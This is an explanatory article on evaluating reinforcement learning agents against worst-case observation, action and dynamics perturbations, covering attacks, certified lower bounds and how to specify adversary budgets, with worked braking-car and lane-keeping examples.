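# Worst-case evaluation of reinforcement learning agents for certified robustness and high-stakes deployment

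## Why a high average reward is not enough for high-stakes use

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Researchers have trained agents to play video games, make simulated robots walk and drive simulated cars. They usually judge an agent by the average reward it collects over many test runs.

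In worst-case evaluation, the evaluator limits how far a disturbance may alter the agent's observations or environment, then asks how low the worst disturbance within those limits can drive the reward. An agent with a perfect average reward can still get the minimum score on this test because of changes too small for a person to notice.

### Agents, policies and returns

An agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At each step the environment has a state, which includes everything about it that affects what happens next. For a car, that would be its position and speed, the shape of the road and the other vehicles nearby. The agent receives an observation, a reading of the state that may be wrong, and responds with an action such as braking. The environment then moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A run from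 start to finish is called an episode. This setup is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state doesn't depend on anything earlier.

The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network, and the policy then stays fixed in the evaluations described here.

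The return is the total reward of one episode. Most definitions discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives one step from now and 8.1 if it arrives two steps from now. The same policy produces different returns on different runs because of chance, so researchers report the expected return, which is the average over all the ways an episode might go. The expected return when nothing disturbs the agent is its nominal return, which many papers call the natural reward.

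The difference between the true state and what an agent observes matters for safety. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates are slightly off, the car may drive into a wall, even though the error doesn't change where the car or the wall actually is. They model this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which an adversary alters what the agent observes while the true state evolves by its usual rules. The adversary can be a person, or it can represent the worst measurement error a sensor might produce.

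### The question of the strongest adversary

How badly can such an adversary hurt a given agent? Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, put the question in a form that an evaluator can work with. They fix a budget, written ε, which is the largest change the adversary may make to the observation at each step. For a video game whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 means that no pixel may change by more than a thousandth of that range. An adversary that keeps to the budget is admissible. The question is then what return the policy earns under the strongest admissible adversary. In symbols, if J(π, ν) is the expected return of policy π when adversary ν alters its observations, the worst-case return is

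W(π) = the minimum of J(π, ν) over all admissible ν.

Sun and colleagues give two reasons for evaluating an agent's worst-case performance. First, earlier work had found that well-trained agents can fail under small disturbances at test time, which makes them risky to deploy in high-stakes applications. The paper's ethics statement lists autonomous driving, market-making and security monitoring as examples. Second, they argue that worst-case evaluation is important for understanding an agent's weaknesses and improving its "certified robustness", meaning robustness that has been proved rather than only observed.

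*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) names driving, healthcare and robot control as areas where a wrong decision may have serious consequences. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) considers small drones that must keep apart while relying on degraded or falsified GPS signals, and gives an approximate formula for the most damaging observation error.

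### A braking car

The average and the worst case can differ even in a very small example. A car is either Far from an obstacle or Near it, and it can Go or Brake.

| True state | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Go | 1 | The car moves to Near |
| Far | Brake | 0 | The car stays at Far |
| Near | Brake | 10 | The car stops safely and the episode ends |
| Near | Go | −100 | The car hits the obstacle and the episode ends |

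Every episode starts at Far, and the discount factor is 0.9. The policy goes when the sensor reads "Far" and brakes when it reads "Near". The adversary may swap the two readings at any step, but it cannot affect the car, the brakes or the obstacle.

With no disturbance, the car goes and earns 1, then brakes and earns 10 one step later. The return is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and no other policy can do better.

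Now suppose that the sensor has a random fault and swaps the reading 1% of the time, independently at each step. It is easiest to work backward from the obstacle. At Near, the car brakes 99% of the time and crashes 1% of the time, so the expected return from there is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9. Let V be the expected return from Far. With probability 0.99 the car goes, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 8.9 = 9.01. With probability 0.01 it brakes, earns nothing and faces the same prospects one step later, which is worth 0.9V. So

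V = 0.99 × 9.01 + 0.01 × 0.9V,

which gives V ≈ 9.0. The fault has cost the car about a tenth of its return.

A deliberate attacker might try to block the policy's preferred action at every step. At Far the preferred action is Go, so the attacker shows "Near" and the car brakes. This repeats at every step, so the car never moves and its return is 0. Sun and colleagues call this kind of attacker myopic because it does as much damage as it can now without planning ahead.

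The strongest attacker leaves the first reading alone, so the car correctly reads "Far", goes, and earns 1 point. Once the car is Near, the attacker shows it "Far", and the car drives into the obstacle. The return is 1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89. This attacker swaps only one reading in the episode, while the myopic attacker swaps every reading and does no more harm than keeping the car parked. Sun and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with an example in which the strongest adversary leads the agent into a trap that a myopic one never reaches.

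So one policy, under one set of rules, has returns of 10, about 9.0, 0 and −89. Only the last is its worst-case return.

### Bounds from above and below

The car example is simple enough to solve by hand. For realistic agents, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, describe the worst-case return as practically impossible to compute. Finding the worst disturbance at each state is already NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. An evaluator can still compute lower and upper bounds on the worst-case return.

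The upper number comes from an attack, that is, a particular adversary that somebody has found. The worst-case return is a minimum over all admissible adversaries, so it cannot be higher than the return under any one of them. An evaluator of the braking car who had thought only of the myopic attacker could correctly report that the worst-case return is at most 0. That statement is true, and it is also 89 points too optimistic. (In practice the evaluator estimates the return under attack from a limited number of episodes, so sampling error comes on top.)

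The lower number comes from a certificate, which is a proof, under stated assumptions, that the agent's total reward cannot fall below a given level. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines this level as a lower bound that holds when the adversary may use its full budget at every time step. A certificate can hold even if the attack changes individual actions, as in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021), which guarantees that total reward stays above a threshold.

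Every episode for the car spends at least one step at Far, where no reward is negative, so the −100 for a collision is always discounted by at least one step. This gives a crude certificate that the return cannot fall below −90. Together with the myopic attack, it places the worst-case return between −90 and 0. The gap is the difference between the lowest return found by attack and the highest proven lower bound. Here the gap is 90, which leaves open whether the car crashes at all.

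The stronger attack lowers the upper number to −89 and shrinks the gap to 1. A more careful proof closes the remaining gap. The car can reach Near only by going, which earns 1 point on the step just before the collision. If the collision comes k steps after the start, the return is 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ × 1 − 0.9ᵏ × 100 = −89 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, which is lowest when k = 1. Episodes without a collision never have a negative return. So no attack can push the return below −89, and the stronger attack reaches that value.

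*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "gap" in a second sense, to mean the difference between the nominal return and the worst-case return. This difference measures how much harm an adversary can do, and it is 99 for the braking car. The gap between attack and certificate, which measures how much the evaluator still does not know about the worst case, is 0 for the same car.

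A wide gap between the reward measured under attack and the certified floor may come from a weak attack or a loose proof, and an evaluator can't tell which from the gap alone. Wu and colleagues compared the two figures for agents trained by nine different methods, and the rewards under attack never fell below the certified floors, as they should not. But some agents that did equally well under attack had vastly different certified floors, so an evaluator with only the attack results would have rated them equal. Relying on the floor alone can also mislead. In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with attackers who tamper with training data, measured rewards were well above the certified floor, so the floor alone would have made the agents look much weaker than they were under the tested attacks.

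Some numbers look like lower bounds on reward but are not, and so cannot serve as certificates. One example is Greedy Worst-Case Reward, a shortcut that Oikarinen and colleagues propose because the exact calculation takes so much computation. At each step, it works out which actions a disturbance might cause and follows the one the agent rates lowest. In a small test on the Atari game Freeway, it usually matched a much slower calculation that does give a lower bound, but at two of the five budgets it came out too high on 3 of 40 episodes. It would fail completely on the braking car. At Far, the agent rates braking lower than going, so the shortcut would keep the car parked forever and return 0, which is the same error the myopic attacker makes.

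Sun and colleagues generate attacks by training a second agent to direct the disturbances. Even a strong attack certifies nothing, because a stronger one may exist. Attacks can contribute to certified robustness only indirectly, by exposing agents that seemed robust only because the tests were weak and by capping how much a better proof could improve the guarantee. Past results give some reason to insist on the distinction between attacks and certificates. Oikarinen and colleagues cite 13 published defenses for image classifiers, all later broken by more advanced attacks, and both Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues present certificates as a way to end this contest between attackers and defenders. Oikarinen and colleagues nevertheless refuse to call their own training method a "certified defense", because it cannot provide certificates for data the agent has not yet seen, and they warn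 that such terms can sound very convincing to people outside the field.

### What random noise tests and averages leave out

A common robustness check that takes little computation is to add random noise to the observations and see whether the score holds up. Noise that stays within the budget is an admissible adversary, so this test gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case return, but the bound is usually very loose. Sun and colleagues measured how much results under random noise and under deliberate attack can differ for agents with no special robustness training. The table gives average rewards for five of their tasks: three Atari video games, in which the agent sees the screen, and two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Ant.

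| Task | Budget per step | No disturbance | Random noise | Sun and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 0 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 160 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −2,580 |

In Pong, 21 is a perfect score and −21 is the worst score the rules permit. The agent still scored 21 under random noise, but it scored −21 under a deliberately chosen disturbance of the same size. Other attacks on the same agent with the same budget left it with average scores of 20, 15, 14, −10 and −14, and any of these might have been mistaken for the worst case if the evaluator had stopped there. Pong is unusual in that no proof is needed to show that −21 is the worst case, because the rules allow nothing lower.

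The explanation is probably much the same as for the braking car. Random changes rarely line up in the direction that would mislead the network most, and even more rarely do so at the moment when a mistake is fatal, whereas an attacker chooses both the direction and the moment. Noise tests are still useful for estimating the effect of ordinary sensor faults, and Hopper lost a third of its reward to noise alone. But running more of the same noise only makes that estimate more precise, and brings the evaluator no closer to the worst case.

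Average reward may also fail to show that agents have become less safe. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) counted safety violations separately from reward for teams of agents that control a simulated hand. With one of the training methods, random noise caused no violations, but deliberately chosen disturbances caused some and slightly increased the average reward.

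An average also lets good episodes offset bad ones. The braking car with the 1% fault crashes in one episode out of a hundred and still averages about 9.0 out of 10. If the fault strikes one reading in 10,000, the average rises to 9.99, and a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of showing no crashes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical company for which one accident caused by its car outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company could estimate the car's typical performance very quickly, but that estimate would barely help it decide whether to put the car on the road.

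Averages can even rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose a second car always brakes, whatever it reads. Its nominal return is 0, compared with 10 for the sensible policy. But swapping its reading can't change what it does, so its worst-case return is also 0, compared with −89 for the sensible policy. Zhang and colleagues construct a similar toy case in which the best ordinary policy earns nothing under attack, while a random policy still earns something.

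The trained agent with the highest reward under normal conditions can have the lowest reward under attack. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compares six robust training methods on three simulated robots. On two of the three, the method with the highest reward without attack had the lowest reward under the strongest attack found. On the two-legged Walker2d, the top agent's reward fell from 6,403 to 185, while another agent's fell from 4,627 to 2,155. Averaging across attacks does not solve the problem. When Andam and colleagues ranked five agents by mean or median return across 432 attacks, the top-ranked agent had failed catastrophically under some of them.

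The nominal return still matters. The car that always brakes has the better worst case but is useless for transport. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports that agents that choose the action with the best worst-case value can be overly cautious when no attacker is present. Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on which disturbances are possible. If a second, independent sensor made it impossible to mistake Near for Far, the −89 outcome could no longer occur. The worst an attacker could then do to the sensible policy is keep the car parked at Far, for a return of 0, which is no worse than what the car that always brakes earns on every run.

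## Deciding what the adversary may do

The braking car's worst-case return of −89 holds only for an adversary that may only swap the two sensor readings. An evaluator therefore has to write down the admissible set (all the adversaries the rules permit) before looking for an attack or a proof.

### Why there must be limits

Zhang and colleagues point out that the problem can become trivial if the adversary may alter observations without any bound. Suppose that a car's policy uses each of its actions in some situation, so that one observation makes it brake and another makes it steer hard left. An adversary that can show the car any observation can then produce any action at any moment, so it is in effect driving the car. The worst-case return is whatever the worst possible driver would get. Careful and careless policies therefore get the same score, and evaluators can't use it to choose between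 them. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) describe this more generally in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, where they note that every action in every state has the same minimal value if the set of changes the adversary may make is large enough.

Enlarging an admissible set can only lower the worst-case return or leave it unchanged, because the minimum is then over more adversaries. A certificate proved for one set therefore also holds for every subset, and an attack found in one set remains valid in every superset. The converse does not follow in either case. A claim that an agent's worst-case return is 800 is meaningful only if the evaluator specifies the set. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) found that most studies use their own code, budgets and measures, which makes claims of robustness hard to compare.

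### What the adversary disturbs

Adversaries most often target observations, but they can also interfere with the agent's actions. In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) let an adversary change each action by up to ε before it takes effect. A worn steering rack could cause a similar error by turning the wheels slightly too far. They also test adversaries that disturb observations and actions together. In driving, other road users can be adversaries too.

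Robust Markov decision processes model changes in the environment's dynamics. In an ordinary Markov decision process, each state and action has one probability distribution over next states. In a robust one, the evaluator knows only that this distribution lies somewhere in a set, and the adversary picks the one that hurts the policy most. The agent still sees the true state, whereas in an SA-MDP the adversary changes what the agent observes and leaves the dynamics alone. Zhang and colleagues recommend the robust version for changes in physical parameters such as mass.

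Suppose that the braking car has a perfect sensor but its brakes may fail with any probability up to 10%. At the worst probability, 10%, reaching Near is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, so the return is 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1. The same policy has a worst-case return of −89 with a bad sensor, so neither result can be used in place of the other. An adversary that controls the dynamics can also lower the return of a policy that ignores its sensors, which no observation adversary can do.

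The shape of the set also affects how hard it is to compute the worst case. A set is rectangular if the adversary may choose the probabilities separately for each state, or for each pair of state and action. Efficient algorithms exist for such sets. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that the problem can be NP-hard even for a fixed policy if the choices are linked, for example because one level of road friction applies at every bend. In the proof, an agent moves around a network and earns reward only at its starting point, so the adversary tries to delay each return for as long as possible. Deciding whether it can achieve the longest possible delay is equivalent to deciding whether the network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, which is known to be NP-hard.

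Rectangular sets are easier to handle but often too pessimistic. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) object in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* that using these sets in effect assumes every parameter takes its worst value at once, which rarely happens. A floor proved for a rectangular set still holds for any linked set inside it, but may be much too low.

### How large a disturbance may be

Most studies measure the size of a disturbance with a norm. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the observation. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l0 norm counts how many numbers changed. The table applies all three to invented disturbances of a grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, where brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

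| Disturbance | l∞ | l2 | l0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by one brightness level out of 255 | 0.004 | 0.39 | 10,000 |
| Thin fog over a black image moves every pixel 20% of the way to white | 0.2 | 20 | 10,000 |
| A white sticker covers 10 by 10 black pixels | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| A half-black, half-white image shifts sideways by one pixel | 1 | 10 | 100 |

An l∞ budget of 1/255 permits only the first row. The fog is 51 times that budget, and the sticker is 255 times, as is glare that turns a dark patch white. Raising the budget to 51/255 would permit the fog, but also every other pattern of that size, including finely tuned speckle that no weather produces. The sticker and the shift in the last two rows are the same size in all three norms, although the sticker hides part of the scene and hardly anyone would notice the shift. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) likewise say in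 *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that one-pixel shifts are large in any such norm for most images.

Noise within a pixel budget can be large enough to see and still leave the meaning of the scene unchanged. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a standard attack on a simulated car's front camera uses a budget of 15/255. The noise is obvious, but the pedestrians at the crosswalk are still there. Such an attack can still work, because the network may react to patterns that mean nothing to a person, but it doesn't test how the agent handles bad visibility.

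Norms are easier to interpret when the observation is a short list of measured quantities, but each quantity needs its own limit or scale. A single ε for a list that includes meters and degrees would treat an error of one meter like an error of one degree. The choice of norm also affects how much change a given ε allows. Mohan and colleagues include a highway-driving task in which the agent receives 25 numbers, and they use l∞ budgets for agents with a fixed set of actions and l2 budgets for agents with continuous controls. With the same ε, the l∞ budget allows all 25 numbers to change by ε at once, for a total l2 change of 5ε, while the l2 budget allows a total change of only ε. Results from the two kinds of agent at the same ε are therefore not comparable.

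### Limits per step and limits per episode

Budgets usually apply at each step. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attacks at every step from attacks at a few chosen steps. A per-step budget permits both, since the adversary can always leave an observation unchanged.

An episode budget limits the total. Mannor and colleagues allow the environment to deviate from its normal behavior at most D times, on the grounds that independent faults rarely pile up. They also give a formula for choosing D. If m is the expected number of faults in an episode, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual number is no more than

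D = m + (L/3) × (1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = ln(1/δ).

Their theorem is about rewards and transition probabilities, but the same count works for sensor readings. Take an episode of 1,000 steps with a 0.1% chance of a faulty reading at each step, so that m = 1. For δ = 0.001, the formula gives 7.7, so at least 99.9% of episodes have no more than 7 faults. A per-step rule would allow a fault at all 1,000 steps. The formula is cautious here, since more than 7 faults would occur in only about one episode in 100,000. But the calculation assumes that faults are independent, so it doesn't hold when, for example, a dirty lens spoils hundreds of readings in a row.

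Under an episode budget, the adversary can use one of its remaining faults at each state or do nothing. Mannor and colleagues work backward from the end of the episode and take the option that is worse for the agent each time, which requires a separate value for every combination of state and remaining faults. A small episode budget doesn't always protect the agent. The braking car still gets −89 when D = 1, because its strongest attacker needs only one false reading.

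### What the adversary knows and remembers

Security researchers call an attacker "white-box" if it knows the model's internals and "black-box" if it can only query the model and watch the results. Sun, Liu and colleagues assume an attacker that knows the policy and its defenses and sees the true state in real time. A certificate against this attacker also holds for a faulty sensor, because it covers all allowed disturbances, including those the sensor would produce only by very bad luck. Limited knowledge matters if it restricts which disturbances are possible. For example, someone who prints a sticker in advance can't redesign it as the car approaches.

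Zhang and colleagues also assume that the adversary has no memory, so its disturbance depends only on the current state. This doesn't weaken the adversary if the policy also has no memory and the budget applies at each step. With the policy fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which it gains whatever the agent loses, and such a process always has a best strategy that depends only on the current state. This guarantee no longer holds if the agent averages its last few readings, or if the adversary has to track a budget for the whole episode.

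The evaluator must also decide whether the adversary fixes its choices in advance or adapts them as the system runs. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a system that moves at random to one of two states, where the adversary is allowed only one deviation. An adaptive adversary waits to see which state comes up and uses its deviation there, while a non-adaptive one has to pick a state before the system moves.

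Changing what the adversary may do can reverse the ranking of two policies. Grand-Clément describes an agent that repeatedly picks one of two actions, one of which leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. A policy that flips a coin every time has an expected return of about 2.4 when γ = 0.9. A policy that flips a coin once, sees which action was right and sticks with it gets about 4.3 if the adversary fixed the right action at the start. If the adversary may switch after the first round, the second policy gets only 0.45, while the first still gets 2.4. An adversary that cannot switch is like fixed road friction, and one that can is more like gusting wind.

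### From sensor error to a budget

Zhang and colleagues suggest bounded measurement error as a natural admissible set. Someone evaluating a driving agent could derive this set from data sheets and calibration records. The figures below are assumptions, not measurements.

Suppose a car's estimate of its position across the lane has a bias of up to 5 cm that barely changes during a drive, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations covers 99.7% of readings. But at 10 readings per second, a 100-second episode contains 1,000 readings, and about 93% of episodes would have at least one outside the limit. A certificate based on that limit would apply to very few drives. With a limit of five standard deviations, only about one episode in 1,700 would have a reading outside it. The budget is then 5 cm of bias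 plus 5 cm of noise, so ε = 10 cm. Real errors often have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the evaluator should check the limit against recorded data.

An evaluator can use the same records to limit how fast the error may change. The bias hardly moves in a tenth of a second, so almost all of the change between two readings comes from noise, which can change by at most 10 cm, from +5 cm to −5 cm. No sensor of this kind would jump from an error of +10 cm to −10 cm in one step, though an adversary limited only by ε could.

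### The objection that these adversaries are unrealistic

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most research on defenses against small, norm-bounded changes has little to do with real security. They looked for a real system whose attackers would be limited to indistinguishable changes and found no compelling example. Subtly altering a stop sign to fool self-driving cars, the usual example, takes skill and may not work, whereas anyone can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Signs also blow down in the wind, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a car would be better if it resisted tiny changes more reliably but read ordinary signs less accurately.

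Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, supports the objection with experiments on Atari games. Simple changes to the image, made without knowledge of the agent's network, did about as much harm as an optimized attack. In Pong, the optimized attack lowered the agent's score to −20.8, just above the minimum of −21. A rotation of 3 degrees lowered it to −20.6, and slight blurring or a shift of one or two pixels lowered it to −21. Korkmaz set the strength of the changes separately for each game, so the results show that such failures are easy to find, but not how often an ordinary camera would cause them.

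Korkmaz also tested agents trained to resist norm-bounded attacks by the methods of Zhang and colleagues and of Oikarinen and colleagues. The performance of these agents collapsed over a range of brightness changes that left ordinary agents almost unaffected. In the game BankHeist, however, blurring reduced an ordinary agent's score by 98% but reduced the score of an agent trained by Zhang and colleagues' method by less than 1%. These results suggest that robustness within one admissible set is weak evidence of robustness in another.

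The objection is weakest when no attacker is involved, because Gilmer and colleagues direct it at work motivated by security. A limit on measurement error can be justified without an attacker. If a car's position estimate can be off by up to 10 cm in any direction, a norm-bounded set describes the possible errors quite well. The objection is much stronger against pixel budgets used to represent weather or vandalism.

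For cameras, the evaluator can instead define the set by meaningful changes. Changes in brightness and contrast, for instance, turn each pixel s into αs + β, so the evaluator needs to limit only α and β. Oikarinen and colleagues say their training method could extend to changes in rotation, color and brightness.

Sun, Liu and colleagues go further by using an image-generating model to alter what the scene contains. They call an observation realistic if it is close to a state the environment can reach, and history-aligned if it could plausibly follow what the agent has already seen. A sequence of observations is trajectory-faithful if it stays close to the true states. One version of their attack removes the pedestrians from a simulated car's view, and another makes the car appear to have passed the crosswalk. In the environments they tested, the attacks cut reward by more than half and defeated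 every defense they tried.

These definitions capture plausible scenes much better than a pixel norm does, but they are hard to use in a proof. Nobody has a list of all reachable camera images, so Sun, Liu and colleagues estimate realism with a second neural network. The problem of the unlimited adversary also returns. If the attacker can erase a pedestrian from the only camera, no policy that relies on that camera can respond to the pedestrian. The test then shows that the car needs another sensor, but it doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

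An evaluation can also require disturbances to vary smoothly. Liang and colleagues observe that a per-step budget, ε, lets the wind blow hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next. They add a second limit, ε̄, on how much the disturbance may change between consecutive steps. In most of their experiments, ε̄ is a fifth of ε. Setting ε̄ above 2ε has no effect, because two disturbances of size ε can't differ by more than 2ε.

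Liang and colleagues found that, against agents from an earlier robust training method, the attack did more harm when the limit ε̄ was small than when it was large. An exact search could not produce this result, because a looser limit only gives the adversary more options. The searches with looser limits must have missed stronger attacks that were available. They suggest that a narrower range of choices makes good attacks easier to find. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation.

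A fixed budget may also be too harsh in one place and too mild in another. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge, where a disturbance harmless elsewhere makes crossing impossible. They adjust the strength of the attack during training so that the agent can still learn. An evaluator should not do the same, since weakening the adversary wherever the agent is vulnerable would hide the failures the test is meant to find. A budget can reasonably vary with the state if the sensor's accuracy does, as when GPS gets worse in a tunnel.

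### A specification for a lane-keeping agent

The specification below is for an agent that steers a car along a marked highway lane. A separate vision system turns camera images into measurements, which are the agent's only input. All the figures are assumptions, with the error limits derived in the same way as the 10 cm budget.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Episode | 100 seconds, with 10 steps per second |
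| Return | 1 point for each step in the lane, without discounting; the episode ends if the car leaves the lane |
| Operating conditions | Dry road, daylight, intact lane markings |
| Observation error at each step | Up to 10 cm in lane position, 0.5° in heading and 0.2 m/s in speed |
| Change in error between steps | Up to 10 cm, 0.6° and 0.2 m/s |
| Faulty readings | Lane position may take any value on up to 7 steps per episode, with no limit on change at those steps |
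| Steering | Wheel angle may differ from the command by up to 0.2° |
| Road friction | Any coefficient from 0.5 to 0.9, fixed for the whole episode |
| Knowledge | The adversary knows the policy and the true state |
| Memory | The adversary may use the whole history of the episode |
| Excluded | Fog, glare, altered markings, other vehicles, tampering with the camera or software |

The adversary needs memory here to track its last error and its remaining faults. Friction is the same at every bend in the road, so the bends can't be analyzed separately, which makes an exact calculation difficult. An evaluator looking for attacks can try many values of friction, while one looking for a proof can let friction vary freely at every step. Letting it vary gives the adversary more options, so the resulting floor is valid but may be too low.

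A perfect return is 1,000 points. If the worst-case return is also 1,000, no admissible adversary can push the car out of its lane. This result does not apply to the roughly one episode in 600 in which noise in the three measurements exceeds its limits. It also does not apply in fog, unless someone has shown that the vision system's errors in fog stay within the same limits.

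## Finding the strongest attacker

After defining the admissible set, the evaluator has to search it for the adversary that lowers the return most. For the braking car, a short calculation finds this adversary exactly. For a neural network that takes camera images as input, evaluators use searches that may stop before finding it. These searches differ mainly in their planning horizon.

### The exact calculation

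Zhang and colleagues' SA-MDP is an ordinary Markov decision process with an added set B(s) for each state s. B(s) contains the states that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. For the braking car, B(Far) and B(Near) both contain Far and Near.

Let V(s) be the lowest expected return that the adversary can force from state s. It satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

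Here π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it sees ŝ, p is the probability of the next state s′, and R is the reward. The false observation ŝ appears only in π because it changes only the agent's action.

The right-hand side is a Bellman operator, a rule that turns one guess at V into a better one. Zhang and colleagues prove that each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so applying the operator repeatedly converges to the true values from any starting guess.

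When the braking car is at Far, the attacker can make it go by showing "Far" or brake by showing "Near", so the new V(Far) is the smaller of 1 + 0.9V(Near) and 0.9V(Far). At Near, the attacker chooses between a safe stop and a collision, so the new V(Near) is the smaller of 10 and −100. The calculation below starts with both values at zero.

| Round | V(Far) | V(Near) | Best reading to show at Far |
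|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | −100 | "Near" |
| 2 | −89 | −100 | "Far" |
| 3 | −89 | −100 | "Far" |

After one round, the calculation covers only one step, and the strongest attack appears to be the myopic one that keeps the car parked. The second round carries the penalty for a collision at Near back to Far, and keeping the car parked is no longer the strongest attack. The third round changes nothing, so −89 is exact.

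Larger problems take more rounds, especially when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, it takes 459 rounds to guarantee that the initial error falls by a factor of 100.

### Why neural policies need a different method

Every round of the calculation visits every state and tries every observation the adversary may show there. For the simulated robot Hopper, an observation is 11 numbers, and dividing each into just 100 levels gives 10²² states, far too many to list. The formula also requires the transition probabilities, which an evaluator often doesn't know.

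An attacker can be trained with reinforcement learning instead of chosen from a list, because the adversary of a fixed policy faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The state is the true state of the environment, the action is the observation the adversary shows the agent, and the reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A large penalty keeps the adversary's observations within B(s), the set allowed in state s.

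An evaluator can therefore train an attacker by trial and error, using the same algorithms that trained the agent. An optimal attacker exists, but training a neural network is not guaranteed to find it and may produce a much weaker one.

### The best policy against such an adversary

All of this assumes a fixed policy. Choosing the policy with the best worst case is harder, and Zhang and colleagues show that there may be no such policy among memoryless ones. Their example has three states in a ring and γ = 0.99. At each step the agent either stays or moves to the next state. Moving earns 1 point in state 1, while staying earns 1 point in states 2 and 3. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states. The table gives the worst-case return from each starting state.

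| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in states 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Flip a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With no adversary, the policy in the top row earns 100 from every start. An adversary can reduce its return to zero by always showing it a state for which it takes the wrong action. A policy that flips a coin is unaffected because it ignores the observation, and no deterministic policy matches it from all three starts. A policy that moves with a probability of 10% does even better, earning about 61, 66 and 63. But under attack, a policy can earn 100 from state 2 only by staying whatever it observes, and that earns nothing from state 1. So no memoryless policy is best from every start.

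In September 2026, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues proved in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that giving the agent memory does not remove the problem. In the ring, the adversary can send the same sequence of readings from every start, so the agent never learns where it began. A policy that earns 100 from state 2 must stay after every possible sequence, so it earns nothing from state 1, with or without memory.

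A best policy does exist once the evaluator fixes the probability of each starting state. Kaplowitz and colleagues give the first algorithm that finds one to within a chosen error. They split each time step in two, with the adversary choosing in one half and the agent in the other. This turns the SA-MDP into a game where one player sees everything and the other sees only the reports, a type of game that already had a solver. The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the game's value and searches until the two are close.

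Kaplowitz and colleagues found that memory can help either side. In a small game with two decisions, the agent gets 0.25 if both players are memoryless and 0 if both have memory, because the adversary can then adapt its false report to the agent's opening move. In a short version of the Atari game Freeway, with 12 decisions, the agent gets 0.857 with no adversary, 0.759 if both players are memoryless and 0.817 if both have memory. They attribute the higher score with memory to the agent detecting the manipulation.

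The researchers had to choose two similar-looking starting screens to make Freeway a real test, because from the usual start the agent could play a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen. The method is limited to short episodes. On randomly generated games, every two additional steps multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30, so the 1,000-step lane-keeping episode would take far too long to solve.

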